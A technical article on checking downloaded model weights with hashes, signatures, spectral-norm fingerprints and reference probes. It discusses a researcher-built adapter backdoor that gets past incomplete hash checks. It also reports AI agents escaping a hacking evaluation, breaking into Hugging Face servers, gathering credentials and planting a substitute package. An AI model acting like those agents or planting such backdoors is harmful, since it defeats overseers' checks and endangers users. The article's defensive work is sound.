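# Weight fingerprints: detecting modified models with spectral norms and reference probes where hash checks fall short

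## What a hash check proves and where it stops

A weight fingerprint is a small set of statistics computed from the numbers inside a neural network. Comparing it with the same statistics from a trusted copy can show whether the network has changed and roughly by how much. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes, shows whether two files are identical. Reference probes are fixed inputs used to compare a copy's outputs with those recorded earlier from the trusted copy.

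A model's weights are the numbers in its weight matrices, the large tables by which a neural network multiplies its inputs. A language model has hundreds of these tables, and training sets their billions of entries. A person can learn almost nothing about what the model will do by reading them. Google, announcing a software library for signing models, described models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". So anyone who downloads a model from a public repository has to compare it with a version they already trust, called the baseline.

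This is complicated because weights also change for legitimate reasons. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task, and can shift every weight a little. A developer who wants to leave the original matrices unchanged can instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. The common kind, the LoRA adapter, adds a low-rank matrix to an existing one. A low-rank matrix is the product of two much thinner ones, so it takes up little space. Quantisation saves memory by storing the weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which slightly changes nearly every number.

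The change that worries people most is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that benign failures in a model's pipeline can also produce backdoor-like behaviour.

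Fingerprints and probes need a tolerance, the largest deviation from the baseline that the checker accepts without raising an alarm. A hash check has a tolerance of zero. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that a detector flags. Many detectors give each model a score and leave the cut-off to the user. For these, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful model above a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. With 50 harmful and 50 clean models, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the harmful model scores higher in 2,250 of the 2,500 pairs, if no scores tie.

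### Pinning and signing

SHA-256, the usual hash function for model files, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash. The same bytes always give the same hash. Changing one bit anywhere in a 16-gigabyte file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file that matches a given file's hash. In hash pinning, the user records the hash once, from a copy they trust, and refuses any later file whose hash differs.

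If the pinned hash is sound and the file should be identical to the baseline, no statistic can detect a change that the hash check misses. Let *f* be any statistic computed from the weights. If *f*(W) differs from *f*(W₀), where W₀ is the baseline, then at least one entry of W differs from the matching entry of W₀, so the stored bytes differ, and so do the hashes. The same holds for probes, as long as the software around the weights stays the same and the outputs involve no random sampling. The converse often fails, because many edits change the hash but move every statistic by less than a rounding error. A hash also doesn't measure the size of a change, so one flipped bit fails the check in the same way as a different model under the same file name.

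Model signing is the organised way to deliver a pinned hash to the user. In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) format, the publisher lists every file in the bundle with its hash, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizers (the files that govern how text becomes units the model can process). The publisher then signs the whole list with one digital signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the result as a detached signature, a separate file stored alongside the model. To verify it, the user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

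Sigstore, the toolset Google recommends for signing models, ties each signature to a login identity, so developers don't have to guard a long-lived secret key. It also records each signature in a public log, which is meant to prevent a publisher from secretly serving one user a different model from everyone else's. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue. IBM also offers signatures but still labels the feature experimental.

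A valid signature gives a narrow guarantee. According to Google, one team typically trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and somebody builds the result into an application. Google wants a check at each handover: when the model is uploaded to a repository, when a developer selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the starting point for more training. These checks rule out tampering between handovers, but Google states that the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an attacker plants a backdoor during training, the publisher signs it along with the rest of the model, and the signature is still valid.

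### What hashing a large model costs

Hashing time grows in proportion to file size. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that SHA-256 on an ordinary processor takes several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model and can exceed tens of minutes for models near a terabyte. An operator who checks dozens of model variants a day would need hours of computing time. The two Intel researchers use these figures to argue for their own faster system, so the figures are better read as order-of-magnitude estimates than as benchmarks.

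Most operators could tolerate a few minutes per deployment. The paper raises a more serious problem, which is that people avoid the delay by caching the result of an earlier check, and that result goes stale if anyone modifies the weights afterwards. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, using a Merkle tree. This method hashes pieces of the model in parallel, then hashes the hashes until a single value remains. After an update, only the hashes of the changed pieces and the hashes above them need recomputing. Their claim of under a millisecond per gigabyte looks optimistic, since it implies reading more than a terabyte a second, which is about the whole memory bandwidth they quote for a GPU.

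None of this is a reason to use weight statistics instead, because a statistic that covers all the weights has to read the same bytes, and some in use take far more arithmetic than a hash.

### Cases that a hash leaves open

The argument above holds only if the pin is sound, the file ought to be identical, and the pin covers the bytes in question. Each row of the table describes a case where one of these conditions fails. The template in the fourth row is the file that wraps a user's message in the markup a chat model uses.

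| Case | Baseline that remains | Weight statistics | Reference probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest format conversion or quantisation | The pinned original | Usable, with a tolerance for rounding | Usable, with a tolerance |
| Honest fine-tuning | The pinned parent model | Show the size and shape of the change, but not whether anyone wanted it | Weak, since outputs ought to differ |
| Pin recorded from a copy already altered | None, unless an earlier or independent copy exists | No use: the fingerprint has the same fault as the pin | No use, for the same reason |
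| Adapter, configuration or template outside the pin | The publisher's complete set of files | Original matrices unchanged; an added adapter has matrices of its own to examine; a template has none | Usable if the change shows on the chosen inputs |
| Memory altered after loading | The pinned file, or a record of memory made just after loading | Usable on weights read back from memory | Usable on the running model |
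| Model served remotely | Outputs recorded from a trusted copy, or from the service at an earlier date | No use: outsiders cannot read the weights | The only comparison left |

In the mildest case, a hash check fails even though the model's numbers haven't changed. Sigstore's *model_signing*, a library for producing and checking signatures, can hash files or shards of files but not yet individual tensors (a tensor is an array of numbers, and a weight matrix is a two-dimensional tensor). If a developer saves the same weights again, split across a different number of files, verification will therefore fail. Hashing the tensors themselves would fix this, and Sharif defines a weight signature that way in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft is one individual's proposal, not a standard.

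Quantisation changes the numbers, but an exact check may still be possible. A user who has the pinned original can run the same conversion tool with the same settings and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the copy they received. This works only if the tool gives identical output on every run and the publisher has stated the settings. Otherwise, somebody trustworthy has to sign the converted file. Spoczynski and Melara point out that this work multiplies quickly, since every round of fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning (removing weights that matter little) needs a new measurement and a new signature. Sharif's draft includes a signed record for quantised versions. If a copy arrives without such a record and nobody can repeat the conversion, the only check left is a comparison within a tolerance. A small deviation doesn't prove the copy safe, because some harmful behaviour appears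 only after quantisation.

Fine-tuning is harder to check because it is supposed to change the weights. If the changes are stored in a separate adapter, the parent model's files are unchanged and still match their pinned hash, and the adapter needs a pinned hash of its own. Once a developer merges the adapter into the original matrices, or fine-tunes them directly, the weights no longer match any hash of the parent. Statistics can then measure how far the weights moved, but whether that distance is acceptable depends on what the developer said they were doing.

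### A pin from the wrong copy

If somebody altered the model before the user recorded its hash, every later check will pass. A fingerprint computed from the same copy is equally wrong, because it stores the altered statistics as the normal ones, and recorded probe outputs are wrong in the same way. Running all three checks adds no protection here, since they share one bad baseline. Only an earlier copy, or a hash that arrived by a separate route, will expose the alteration. (Some detectors work without a baseline, by comparing a suspect model with what is typical of clean ones. That is a different and weaker kind of evidence.)

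From 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public repository from which developers download models. An intruder with that sort of access might in principle replace the weights of a popular model, and the site would then display a correct hash for the replacement file.

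The published accounts do not say that this happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that the site hosts). OpenAI's later technical report describes agents that ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They collected 14 user credentials from a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. They also modified a private source-code repository and opened a request to merge the change, but it closed without a merge or a release. OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion mentions no altered model weights. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction on 27 July. According to Dubach's summary of it in a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident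 in Plain English*, the agents obtained write permissions, and the company found no unauthorised commit or package that had shipped through its software supply chain.

The supply-chain finding covers Hugging Face's own software, not the models its users upload. The statement about models came out while the company was still assessing the damage to customer data, and the disclosure doesn't describe how the company checked. A user who had pinned a model's hash before July could check whether that model had changed without relying on anyone's investigation, but a user who copied the hash from the site afterwards would have only the investigation to rely on.

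OpenAI's report also shows why pinning a package's hash is safer than relying on its name. Some of the agents attacked an internal server that stores software for OpenAI's test machines and got it to save a package they controlled under a trusted package's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine fetched the substitute. A machine that requested the package by name could have received it, but checking for the trusted package's pinned hash would have made the machine refuse it.

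### The 136-kilobyte adapter

A stronger-sounding challenge to hashing comes from the programme of a security conference that OWASP, a foundation for application security, holds in November 2026. In the abstract of a talk scheduled for 5 November, Das (2026) describes a backdoor built from 136 kilobytes of new weights, inserted between two layers of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, Cisco's language model for security work. It activates on a hidden trigger phrase. According to the abstract, it "passes byte-for-byte hash comparison" and escapes every provenance check now in use. (The researchers made this altered version themselves and reported it to Cisco. The abstract doesn't say that Cisco's customers received it.)

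The model's eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, about 120,000 times the size of the adapter. But even a small change to a file changes its hash, so the claim cannot be true of any sound hash that covers the added bytes. The abstract doesn't say which files the hash covered. If the new weights had been added to one of the existing weight files, that file's hash would have changed. So either the adapter was in a separate file and the comparison covered only the original weight files, or the reference hash came from a copy that already contained the adapter.

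The documentation of *weightprobe*, a checking tool presented as the defensive companion to research on this class of backdoor, supports the first reading. It describes the attack as adding a small adapter file to an otherwise clean model directory. Its sample output shows one new file, adapter.safetensors, and an increase from 290 to 293 tensors. The file has no effect unless some configuration or program code loads it, so that configuration or code must also have been left out of the hash.

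On this reading, the gap is real but easy to close. OpenSSF's format covers every file in the bundle, and IBM's instructions tell users to check before verifying that no files "have been added, removed, or modified". A verifier that rejects unlisted files would catch the adapter. The claim about every deployed provenance check therefore looks too strong, unless the adapter was added before the publisher signed. Parts of the abstract suggest this. It correctly notes that a signed manifest proves who shipped a model but not what is inside the weights, which is again the case of the altered baseline.

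*weightprobe* computes a structural hash from the headers of the weight files and the model's configuration. The hash covers the inventory of tensors, most of the configuration, and whether an adapter is present, so inserting an adapter file changes it. Unlike an ordinary hash, it deliberately leaves out the values of the weights. Two honest fine-tunes of one architecture should therefore get the same hash, but the hash will also match after any edit to the existing weights.

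| Change since the baseline | Hash of the weight files only | Signed list of all files | Structural hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to existing weights | Alarm | Alarm | Passes |
| Honest fine-tune, same architecture | Alarm | Alarm | Passes |
| Separate adapter file added | Passes | Alarm, if the verifier rejects unlisted files | Alarm |
| Chat template edited | Passes | Alarm | Passes |

The tool's documentation acknowledges the gap and lists further modes for version 0.2, due in late May 2026, including a fingerprint based on singular values, a tensor-by-tensor comparison with a clean baseline, and probes. The page for *weightprobe* 0.1.1 still lists all of these as planned, but Das's abstract describes a scanner that found the insertion layer without error on the disclosed attack. The researchers had built that backdoor themselves, and the abstract gives no false-alarm rate. Das recommends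 using the workflow alongside signing and behavioural monitoring, and mentions a published stress test that shows where the workflow stops working.

### Changes in memory

A hash check at loading time covers the file on disk, but the model runs from memory, where the weights can change afterwards. Spoczynski and Melara list several ways this can happen: a software flaw lets an attacker overwrite GPU memory, a malicious device writes to memory directly, or someone interferes with the weights as they move from the processor that checked them to the GPU that will use them. Security engineers call the last a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself, inside a region that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. According to their comparison, faster hashing is possible on current hardware, but the isolation and tamper-proof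 verification require a future Intel technology.

Without that hardware, an operator can still read the weights back from memory at intervals and check them. The file's pinned hash may not match the weights in memory, because serving software often splits matrices across several GPUs or converts them to another number format as it loads them. The operator can instead hash the weights in memory immediately after a verified load and compare later readings with that hash. Weights don't change while a model only answers queries, so any difference is a fault or an attack. However, an attacker who controls the program that reads the memory can make it return the original values, which would defeat both a hash and a fingerprint. Probes avoid this weakness because they run through the weights in use.

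The smallest possible change in memory is a bit flip, where one stored bit turns from 0 to 1 or back, through a hardware fault or deliberately. Its effect depends on which bit flips. For example, a weight of 0.01 might be stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the remaining digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes the weight by about 0.00006, which is less than one per cent. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to roughly 3 × 10³⁶, which will ruin the output of any layer that uses it. A hash check fails in both cases. Any measure of the matrix's overall size would jump by dozens of orders of magnitude after the exponent flip but barely move after the last-digit flip. A tolerance loose enough to accept legitimate quantisation would therefore accept the last-digit flip too.

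## Norms and singular values as a summary of a weight matrix

Most of the numbers in a weight fingerprint come from the singular values of the weight matrices. A weight matrix W with *m* rows and *n* columns takes a list *x* of *n* numbers and returns a list W*x* of *m* numbers. We can picture each list as an arrow with a length and a direction. The tips of all the input arrows of length 1 form a sphere, and W turns that sphere into an ellipsoid, stretched more in some directions than in others. The singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

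The singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a product of three matrices, UΣVᵀ. Vᵀ first rotates the input so that the matrix's principal input directions line up with the coordinate axes. Σ then multiplies each coordinate by its singular value, and U rotates the result. (Either rotation may include a reflection.) The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. Everything below applies both to a whole weight matrix and to an update, such as the matrix that a LoRA adapter adds.

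### Measures of size

The spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch any input:

spectral norm = largest value of ‖W*x*‖ / ‖*x*‖ = σ₁

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the spectral norms of a simple network's layers to get an upper limit on how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. When a matrix's spectral norm rises or falls, so does the largest output the matrix can produce from an input of a given length.

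Realistic inputs may fall far short of the worst case. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (Emadi, 2026) studies attention scores, which determine how strongly a language model draws on one word when processing another. In a calibration run on Llama-2-13B, the largest scores almost never exceeded 0.05 per cent of the limit implied by the spectral norm.

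The Frobenius norm measures the total size of the matrix, and it has two equivalent formulas:

Frobenius norm = √(sum of all squared entries) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Summing the squared singular values instead gives the same result, because rotating a matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. A change in the norm shows whether the weights have grown or shrunk overall, but not where. The spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal only when the matrix has a single non-zero singular value. As Miyato and colleagues point out, a matrix of fixed Frobenius norm therefore stretches an input most when its rank is one.

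### Measures of shape

*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) pairs the Frobenius norm with a second statistic, because total size gives no information about how evenly the stretching is spread. Several statistics measure that spread. The simplest is the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

It equals 1 when the matrix stretches only one direction, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. A fall means that the largest singular value has grown relative to the others. A rise means that the stretching has become more even. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, notes that the stable rank is continuous and resists noise. The ordinary rank, by contrast, goes up by one as soon as a singular value changes from zero to a billionth. The stable rank of a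 real matrix can be surprisingly low. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) gives about 15 to 20 for the unembedding matrix of models with three billion parameters. (This matrix turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and its ordinary rank is usually in the thousands.)

Spectral entropy starts by converting each singular value into a share of their sum, *p*ₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). It then applies the usual formula for entropy:

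spectral entropy H = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one direction has the whole sum, and it rises as the shares become more equal. Its units are hard to interpret, so Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed in 2007 to take its exponential:

effective rank = eᴴ

The effective rank is a rough count of the directions that contribute meaningfully to the matrix, and it ranges from 1 to the ordinary rank.

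Concentration is the largest share on its own, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). It moves in the opposite direction to the others, so a rise means that one direction has become more dominant. (Readers who compare papers should check the symbols. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, use E for the sum of the squared singular values, while Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use it for concentration.)

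Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. For a set of values with mean μ, the usual version is

excess kurtosis = average of (value − μ)⁴ / variance² − 3

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a normal distribution. A rise means that a few values lie unusually far from the mean, and a fall means that the extremes have become less pronounced. Pitzalis and colleagues take the kurtosis of the singular values, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take the kurtosis of the matrix's entries. A high figure therefore indicates a few unusually large singular values in the first case and a few unusually large weights in the second. The two figures can differ a great deal for the same matrix, so a fingerprint has to specify which one it stores.

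Doubling every weight doubles both norms but doesn't change the stable rank, entropy, effective rank, concentration or either kind of kurtosis. A fingerprint made only of these shape statistics would therefore not detect a uniform rescaling. Using the Frobenius norm alone would fail to detect any change of shape that keeps the total size constant.

### Two matrices of equal size

A diagonal matrix has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. If those entries are positive, they are its singular values, so we can work out the statistics by hand. The first matrix below has one dominant direction, and the second stretches four directions equally.

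| Statistic | Uneven: diag(9, 3, 3, 1) | Even: diag(5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 9 | 5 |
| Frobenius norm | √(81 + 9 + 9 + 1) = 10 | √(25 + 25 + 25 + 25) = 10 |
| Stable rank | 100 / 81 ≈ 1.23 | 100 / 25 = 4 |
| Shares of the sum | 9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 1/4 each |
| Spectral entropy | 0.324 + 0.314 + 0.314 + 0.173 = 1.125 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 |
| Effective rank | e^1.125 ≈ 3.08 | 4 |
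| Concentration | 9/16 ≈ 0.56 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The Frobenius norm is 10 in both cases, so it can't tell these matrices apart, and every other row of the table can. (Kurtosis is missing because the even matrix's singular values have no variance, and the formula would divide by zero.)

The stable rank and effective rank are the same for the even matrix but not for the uneven one, where the stable rank is little more than one and the effective rank is about three. The stable rank squares the singular values, which gives the largest more weight. In the uneven matrix, the largest makes up 81 per cent of the sum of squares but only 56 per cent of the plain sum. The gap can be much wider in a large matrix. If one singular value is 100 and a thousand others are 1, the stable rank is 1.1 and the effective rank is about 720. Setting half of the singular values of 1 to zero lowers the stable rank only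 to 1.05, but it lowers the effective rank to about 280.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer the effective rank for this reason. They trained a small language model with a penalty that favours low effective rank, then removed the weakest directions from its matrices. The model kept its quality as long as each matrix retained at least as many directions as its effective rank, but got sharply worse with fewer. The threshold may be less clear in models trained without this penalty.

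Xu found some support for the stable rank in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 model families. The stable rank times the fraction of parameters retained predicted how much accuracy the models lost under compression, with a correlation of 0.89 for attention layers under the most predictable compression method. For the other three methods, even the best formula had a correlation of only 0.47 to 0.56. Neither paper studied tampering, but a checker who has computed all the singular values can store both ranks instead of one by adding a single number.

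### Computing the statistics for a large model

Computing the Frobenius norm takes only one pass over the entries. A full singular value decomposition takes much more computation, because the work for a square matrix grows with the cube of its width. An operator could practically run one for each release, but not at every training step.

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without the full decomposition. It starts from a random arrow *v* of length 1 and repeats two steps:

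1. Compute W*v* and rescale it to length 1, giving *u*.
2. Compute Wᵀ*u* and rescale it to length 1, giving a new *v*.

The length of W*v* is then the estimate of σ₁. Each round multiplies the part of *v* along the *k*-th principal direction by σₖ² before rescaling, so the part along the most-stretched direction soon outgrows the rest. For the uneven matrix, if *v* starts with four equal parts, their ratio is 81 : 9 : 9 : 1 after one round and 6,561 : 81 : 81 : 1 after two. The true value of σ₁ is 9, and the estimate is 8.90 after the first round and 8.999 after the second. The estimate converges more slowly when the second singular value is close to the first.

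Emadi runs five rounds after loading a model and then one per training step, reusing the previous arrows because the weights change slowly. This added at most 4.3 per cent to the time of a forward pass (one run of the model on its input) in the four models tested. When the matrix is a product of two others, the method multiplies *v* by each in turn without forming the product. Spectral norms varied by up to a factor of ten between layers, which is a good reason to compare each matrix with its own baseline instead of using one figure for the whole model.

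Five rounds of power iteration are enough for Emadi's purpose, because preventing overflow in 8-bit training allows a wide safety margin. A fingerprint may need to detect a deviation of a fraction of a per cent. Power iteration never overestimates σ₁, but the size of its underestimate depends on the random starting vector, so two runs on identical weights can give slightly different results. To reduce this variation, the checker can run more rounds or use the same starting vector every time.

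Power iteration estimates the spectral norm, which together with the Frobenius norm also gives the stable rank. Entropy, effective rank and concentration require more than these two norms, because all three depend on the sum of the singular values.

For a LoRA adapter, there is a shortcut to the entire set. Its update is the product BA of two thin matrices, B with *r* columns and A with *r* rows. The rank *r* is often 16 or less, so BA has at most that many non-zero singular values even if it has 4,096 rows and columns. A QR factorisation splits a tall matrix into Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R, a small square matrix. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives

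B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ᵀ in this expression adds no stretching, so the non-zero singular values of BA are those of R₁R₂ᵀ, an *r* × *r* matrix. With *r* = 16, the computer decomposes a matrix of 256 entries instead of one with almost 17 million. Pitzalis and colleagues and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues both use this method, although the latter still have to reconstruct BA to get the kurtosis of its entries.

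LoRA software usually multiplies BA by a constant from the adapter's configuration file. Changing that constant changes both norms of the update the model uses but leaves B and A the same, so the checker also needs to read the configuration.

### From 16,777,216 numbers to 512

In an example from Pitzalis and colleagues, one attention projection matrix in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. They divide its update among the layer's 32 attention heads, parallel units that each use their own block of rows. They replace each block's 524,288 entries with 16 descriptors: the eight largest singular values, the sum of all the squared singular values, its square root (the Frobenius norm), the plain sum, the stable rank, the entropy, the effective rank, the concentration and the kurtosis. This reduces the whole projection to 512 numbers, a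 factor of 32,768.

At most 12 of the 16 descriptors are independent, since the other four are simple functions of them. The effective rank, for example, is the exponential of the entropy. These four are still useful because Pitzalis and colleagues feed the descriptors to a linear classifier, which can compute a weighted sum of its inputs but cannot square or divide them.

For 850 adapters of rank 256, the descriptors take 164 mebibytes of memory, while an earlier detector that works on the reconstructed updates would need about 3.3 tebibytes to hold them all at once. Part of this difference arises because the reconstructed updates are larger than the matrices B and A that each adapter stores. At rank 256, B and A contain about 2.1 million numbers per projection, which is 4,096 times as many as the 512 descriptors.

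Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compress much further. They summarise an entire adapter in 20 numbers, using five statistics from each of four attention projections in a single layer. A coarser summary takes less storage but makes local changes harder to detect. If a matrix consists of 32 head blocks with equal Frobenius norms and one block's norm grows by 10 per cent, the norm of the whole matrix grows by only 0.3 per cent.

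Even the full set of singular values omits most of what is in a matrix, because it shows how much the matrix stretches its inputs but not which inputs it stretches or where it sends them. Reversing the order of the entries in the uneven matrix gives diag(1, 3, 3, 9). An input along the first axis now keeps its length instead of growing ninefold, yet every statistic in this section is unchanged. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank stays the same when the matrix is rotated or multiplied by any nonzero number, including −1, which reverses the sign of every output.

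In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the singular values account for 4,096 of the 16,777,216 numbers needed to specify it. The other 16,773,120 describe directions. Dividing the matrix by attention head recovers a little of this directional information, because swapping two heads' blocks also swaps their descriptors. Rotating a single block still leaves all 16 descriptors unchanged.

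## Comparing stored summaries and comparing the weights themselves

A checker can use these statistics in two ways. The cheaper way is to compute them for the baseline once, keep only the results as a stored summary, and later subtract them from the copy's statistics. The more thorough way is to keep the baseline's weights, subtract them from the copy's weights entry by entry, and compute the statistics of the result. This result is the difference matrix:

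ΔW = W − W₀

Here W is the copy's weight matrix and W₀ is the baseline's. The order of subtracting and taking the norm matters, because two matrices can have the same spectral norm even when their difference has a large one.

A stored summary takes up far less space than the full baseline weights, which are needed to compute ΔW. Computing ΔW also requires the two models to have matching tensors of the same shapes, in number formats that the tool can decode. But ΔW contains every change to the weights.

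Researchers who study fine-tuning use both designs. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares two lists of singular values, *s* for the fine-tuned matrix and *s*₀ for the original:

relative spectral distance = ‖*s* − *s*₀‖ / ‖*s*₀‖

This needs only the stored list *s*₀. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for Earth-observation data, starts from the difference matrix instead:

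relative weight change = Frobenius norm of ΔW / Frobenius norm of W₀

*Watch the Weights* (2025) also analyses the difference between fine-tuned and base weights to monitor how fine-tuning has changed a model.

### What a shift in the summary proves

Weyl's inequality connects the two designs. For every *k*, the *k*-th largest singular values of the copy and the baseline satisfy

|σₖ(W) − σₖ(W₀)| ≤ spectral norm of ΔW

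Modifying a weight matrix cannot change any of its singular values by more than the spectral norm of the difference between the original and modified matrices. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes this as stability, meaning that a small change to a matrix makes only small changes to its singular values.

For the largest singular value, the proof is short. For any input *x* of length 1, the copy's output W*x* is the sum of W₀*x* and ΔW*x*, so its length is at most σ₁(W₀) plus the spectral norm of ΔW. The copy's largest singular value therefore exceeds the baseline's by at most the spectral norm of ΔW. Swapping W and W₀ shows that it can fall below the baseline's by at most the same amount.

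*Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) credits Mirsky with a more general bound. Its Frobenius version covers all the singular values at once:

√((σ₁(W) − σ₁(W₀))² + (σ₂(W) − σ₂(W₀))² + …) ≤ Frobenius norm of ΔW

The left side is the distance between the two lists of singular values. Dividing both sides by the Frobenius norm of W₀ shows that the relative spectral distance cannot exceed the relative weight change.

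A checker can use these inequalities to find a lower bound on the change. Suppose the stored spectral norm is 9.0 and the copy's is 9.5. Then ΔW has a spectral norm of at least 0.5, so the output for some input of length 1 has changed by at least 0.5. The true change may be much larger. The bound holds only if both norms are accurate, so a difference smaller than the error of power iteration doesn't show that the weights changed.

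If the summary hasn't changed, the inequalities give a lower bound of zero, which provides no information about how much the weights changed. For example, a baseline of diag(3, 1) and a copy of diag(3, −1) both have singular values of 3 and 1, because singular values are never negative. The two matrices therefore agree on every statistic computed from those values, and the relative spectral distance is zero. But the difference matrix is diag(0, −2), with a spectral norm of 2, and the relative weight change is 2/√10, or 63 per cent. For any input along the second axis, the copy produces the opposite of the baseline's output.

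The kurtosis of the entries does differ between these two matrices (−1.00 for the baseline and −0.81 for the copy), because it doesn't depend only on the singular values. But swapping two rows of a matrix would leave the kurtosis unchanged too.

If a copy has the same spectral norm as the baseline, the spectral norm of ΔW can be anything from zero to twice the baseline's. It reaches that maximum when the copy is −W₀, with every weight's sign reversed.

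### How far ordinary training moves the singular values

Real models come surprisingly close to the two-by-two example. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared language models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, before and after 29 steps of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training. For each step, it measured the cosine similarity between the old and new lists of singular values, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The similarity was above 0.9999 every time, even when the weights had moved relatively far.

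Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, and the larger updates in this study scaled the singular values almost uniformly. A stored norm could detect that scaling. Even with scaling removed, two lists with a cosine of 0.9999 can differ by about 1.4 per cent of their norm, which an accurate summary could detect. But harmless changes may be just as large, so a difference of that size may not justify an alarm.

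To see why the singular values move so little, we can write ΔW in terms of the baseline's own principal directions. If W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, the update in those coordinates is

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

Each diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens an existing route from an input direction to an output direction. Each off-diagonal entry sends part of an input direction to a different output direction. (In a rectangular matrix, part of the update can also lie outside these directions.) When the change is small, the *k*-th singular value moves by approximately the *k*-th diagonal entry, and the off-diagonal entries affect it only to second order. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 4,095 off-diagonal entries for every diagonal one. In ten of the twelve chains of models that Qi and colleagues studied, the diagonal entries accounted for at most 1.1 per cent of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

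They also tested whether the diagonal part mattered to the models' behaviour by removing it from the finished models, keeping the rest of each update, and running five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 steps that had improved the average score by at least one point, the reduced model stayed within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often got stuck repeatedly reconsidering its answer.

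This result shows that useful behaviour can come from changes that barely affect the singular values. It isn't strong evidence that the diagonal directions are especially unimportant, because in most steps removing an equally small random part of the update also did little harm. These developers weren't trying to keep the singular values constant, but someone could do so deliberately during training.

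*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* also found that fine-tuning only mildly rescaled the singular values in most of its models, but they changed substantially more in ConvNeXt image models originally trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. For those models, a stored summary would show ordinary fine-tuning quite clearly.

### A rank-one edit in a large random matrix

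A summary can also fail to shift because the matrix is large and the edit is small beside it. Consider a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Its largest singular value is close to

0.02 × (√4,096 + √4,096) = 0.02 × 128 = 2.56

and its Frobenius norm is about 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.92. Now add a rank-one edit, which takes a single input direction and sends it to a single output direction, stretched by a factor θ. Both directions are chosen at random, without reference to the matrix. By Weyl's inequality, the spectral norm can rise by at most θ. In fact, it may hardly rise at all.

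Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens as such matrices become very large. They scale the entries so that a square random matrix has a largest singular value of 2, and in those units an edit has no effect on the limit of that value until θ exceeds 1. The matrix here is 1.28 times larger than theirs, so the threshold is 1.28. Their formula becomes

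spectral norm after the edit = 2.56 if θ ≤ 1.28, and θ + 1.28²/θ if θ > 1.28

The Frobenius norm rises to approximately √(81.92² + θ²).

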